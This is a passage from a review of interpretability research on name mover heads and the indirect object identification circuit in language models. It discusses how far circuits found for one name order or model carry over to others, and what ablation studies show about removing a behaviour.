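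Critics of grouping can also point to differences in what the members respond to. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traced the signals that direct each head's attention and used a language model to describe them. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last word, which causes name mover head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which used sparse autoencoder features, also found that the roles were the same in both name orders but the details differed.

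The relevant distinctions also vary between models. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped more by sentence wording than by name order. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the same components worked in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language.

Finally, a head can do more than its assigned role describes, and the list of heads assigned to a role can be incomplete. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) confirmed from the weights of GPT-2 small that all three name movers copy names, but found that each also implements many other relations. In GPT-2 medium, it found 31 name-copying heads that earlier work had not labelled as movers. Weights show only what a head can do, so some of the 31 may play no part in these sentences.

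The disagreement is partly about whether different signals amount to different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the study of individual prompts did not test whether a circuit found for one name order works for the other. Their own circuits looked different but were interchangeable. If the circuits for the two name orders are also interchangeable, the label "name mover" is adequate for predicting the intact model's behavior. It could still fail to predict the effects of removing components, because a group behaves as a single variable only when researchers treat all its members alike.

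### Which explanation suits which purpose?

A small circuit or one variable per function is usually enough to predict normal behaviour. Several explanations may fit equally well, but this matters little if they make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues describe this as the pragmatic position, which requires only that an explanation be useful for prediction or control.

Removing a capability requires knowing what happens when several components are missing, so deleting a circuit that leaves out the alternatives can fail to remove it. Chen, Yang and colleagues compared ordinary circuits with circuits of the same size that included both sides of the OR gates. Deleting the circuits with both sides did more damage on all three tasks they tested, including the Mary-and-John task. They also suggest that when one task uses a connection and another works only without it, researchers could safely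 delete the connection if it is one side of an OR gate for the first task, but they haven't tested this.

Removing a circuit can disable a behavior even if the circuit isn't unique. Bayat Makou and colleagues separately deleted each of their 75 copying circuits, and each time the model got at most 1 of 225 test examples right, presumably because the possible circuits share connections that copying requires.

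The most demanding purpose is checking that a behaviour can't return by another route, which requires a conditional account. Researchers have to search the damaged network again, as Punzo and colleagues did for animacy, and test it on prompts where it may rely on different signals, such as prompts with the names in both orders. If the model might be trained further, they also have to test it after more training, since Voita and colleagues found that the remaining heads can take on new functions. Even if a search finds no other route, there may be kinds of route that it couldn't have detected.
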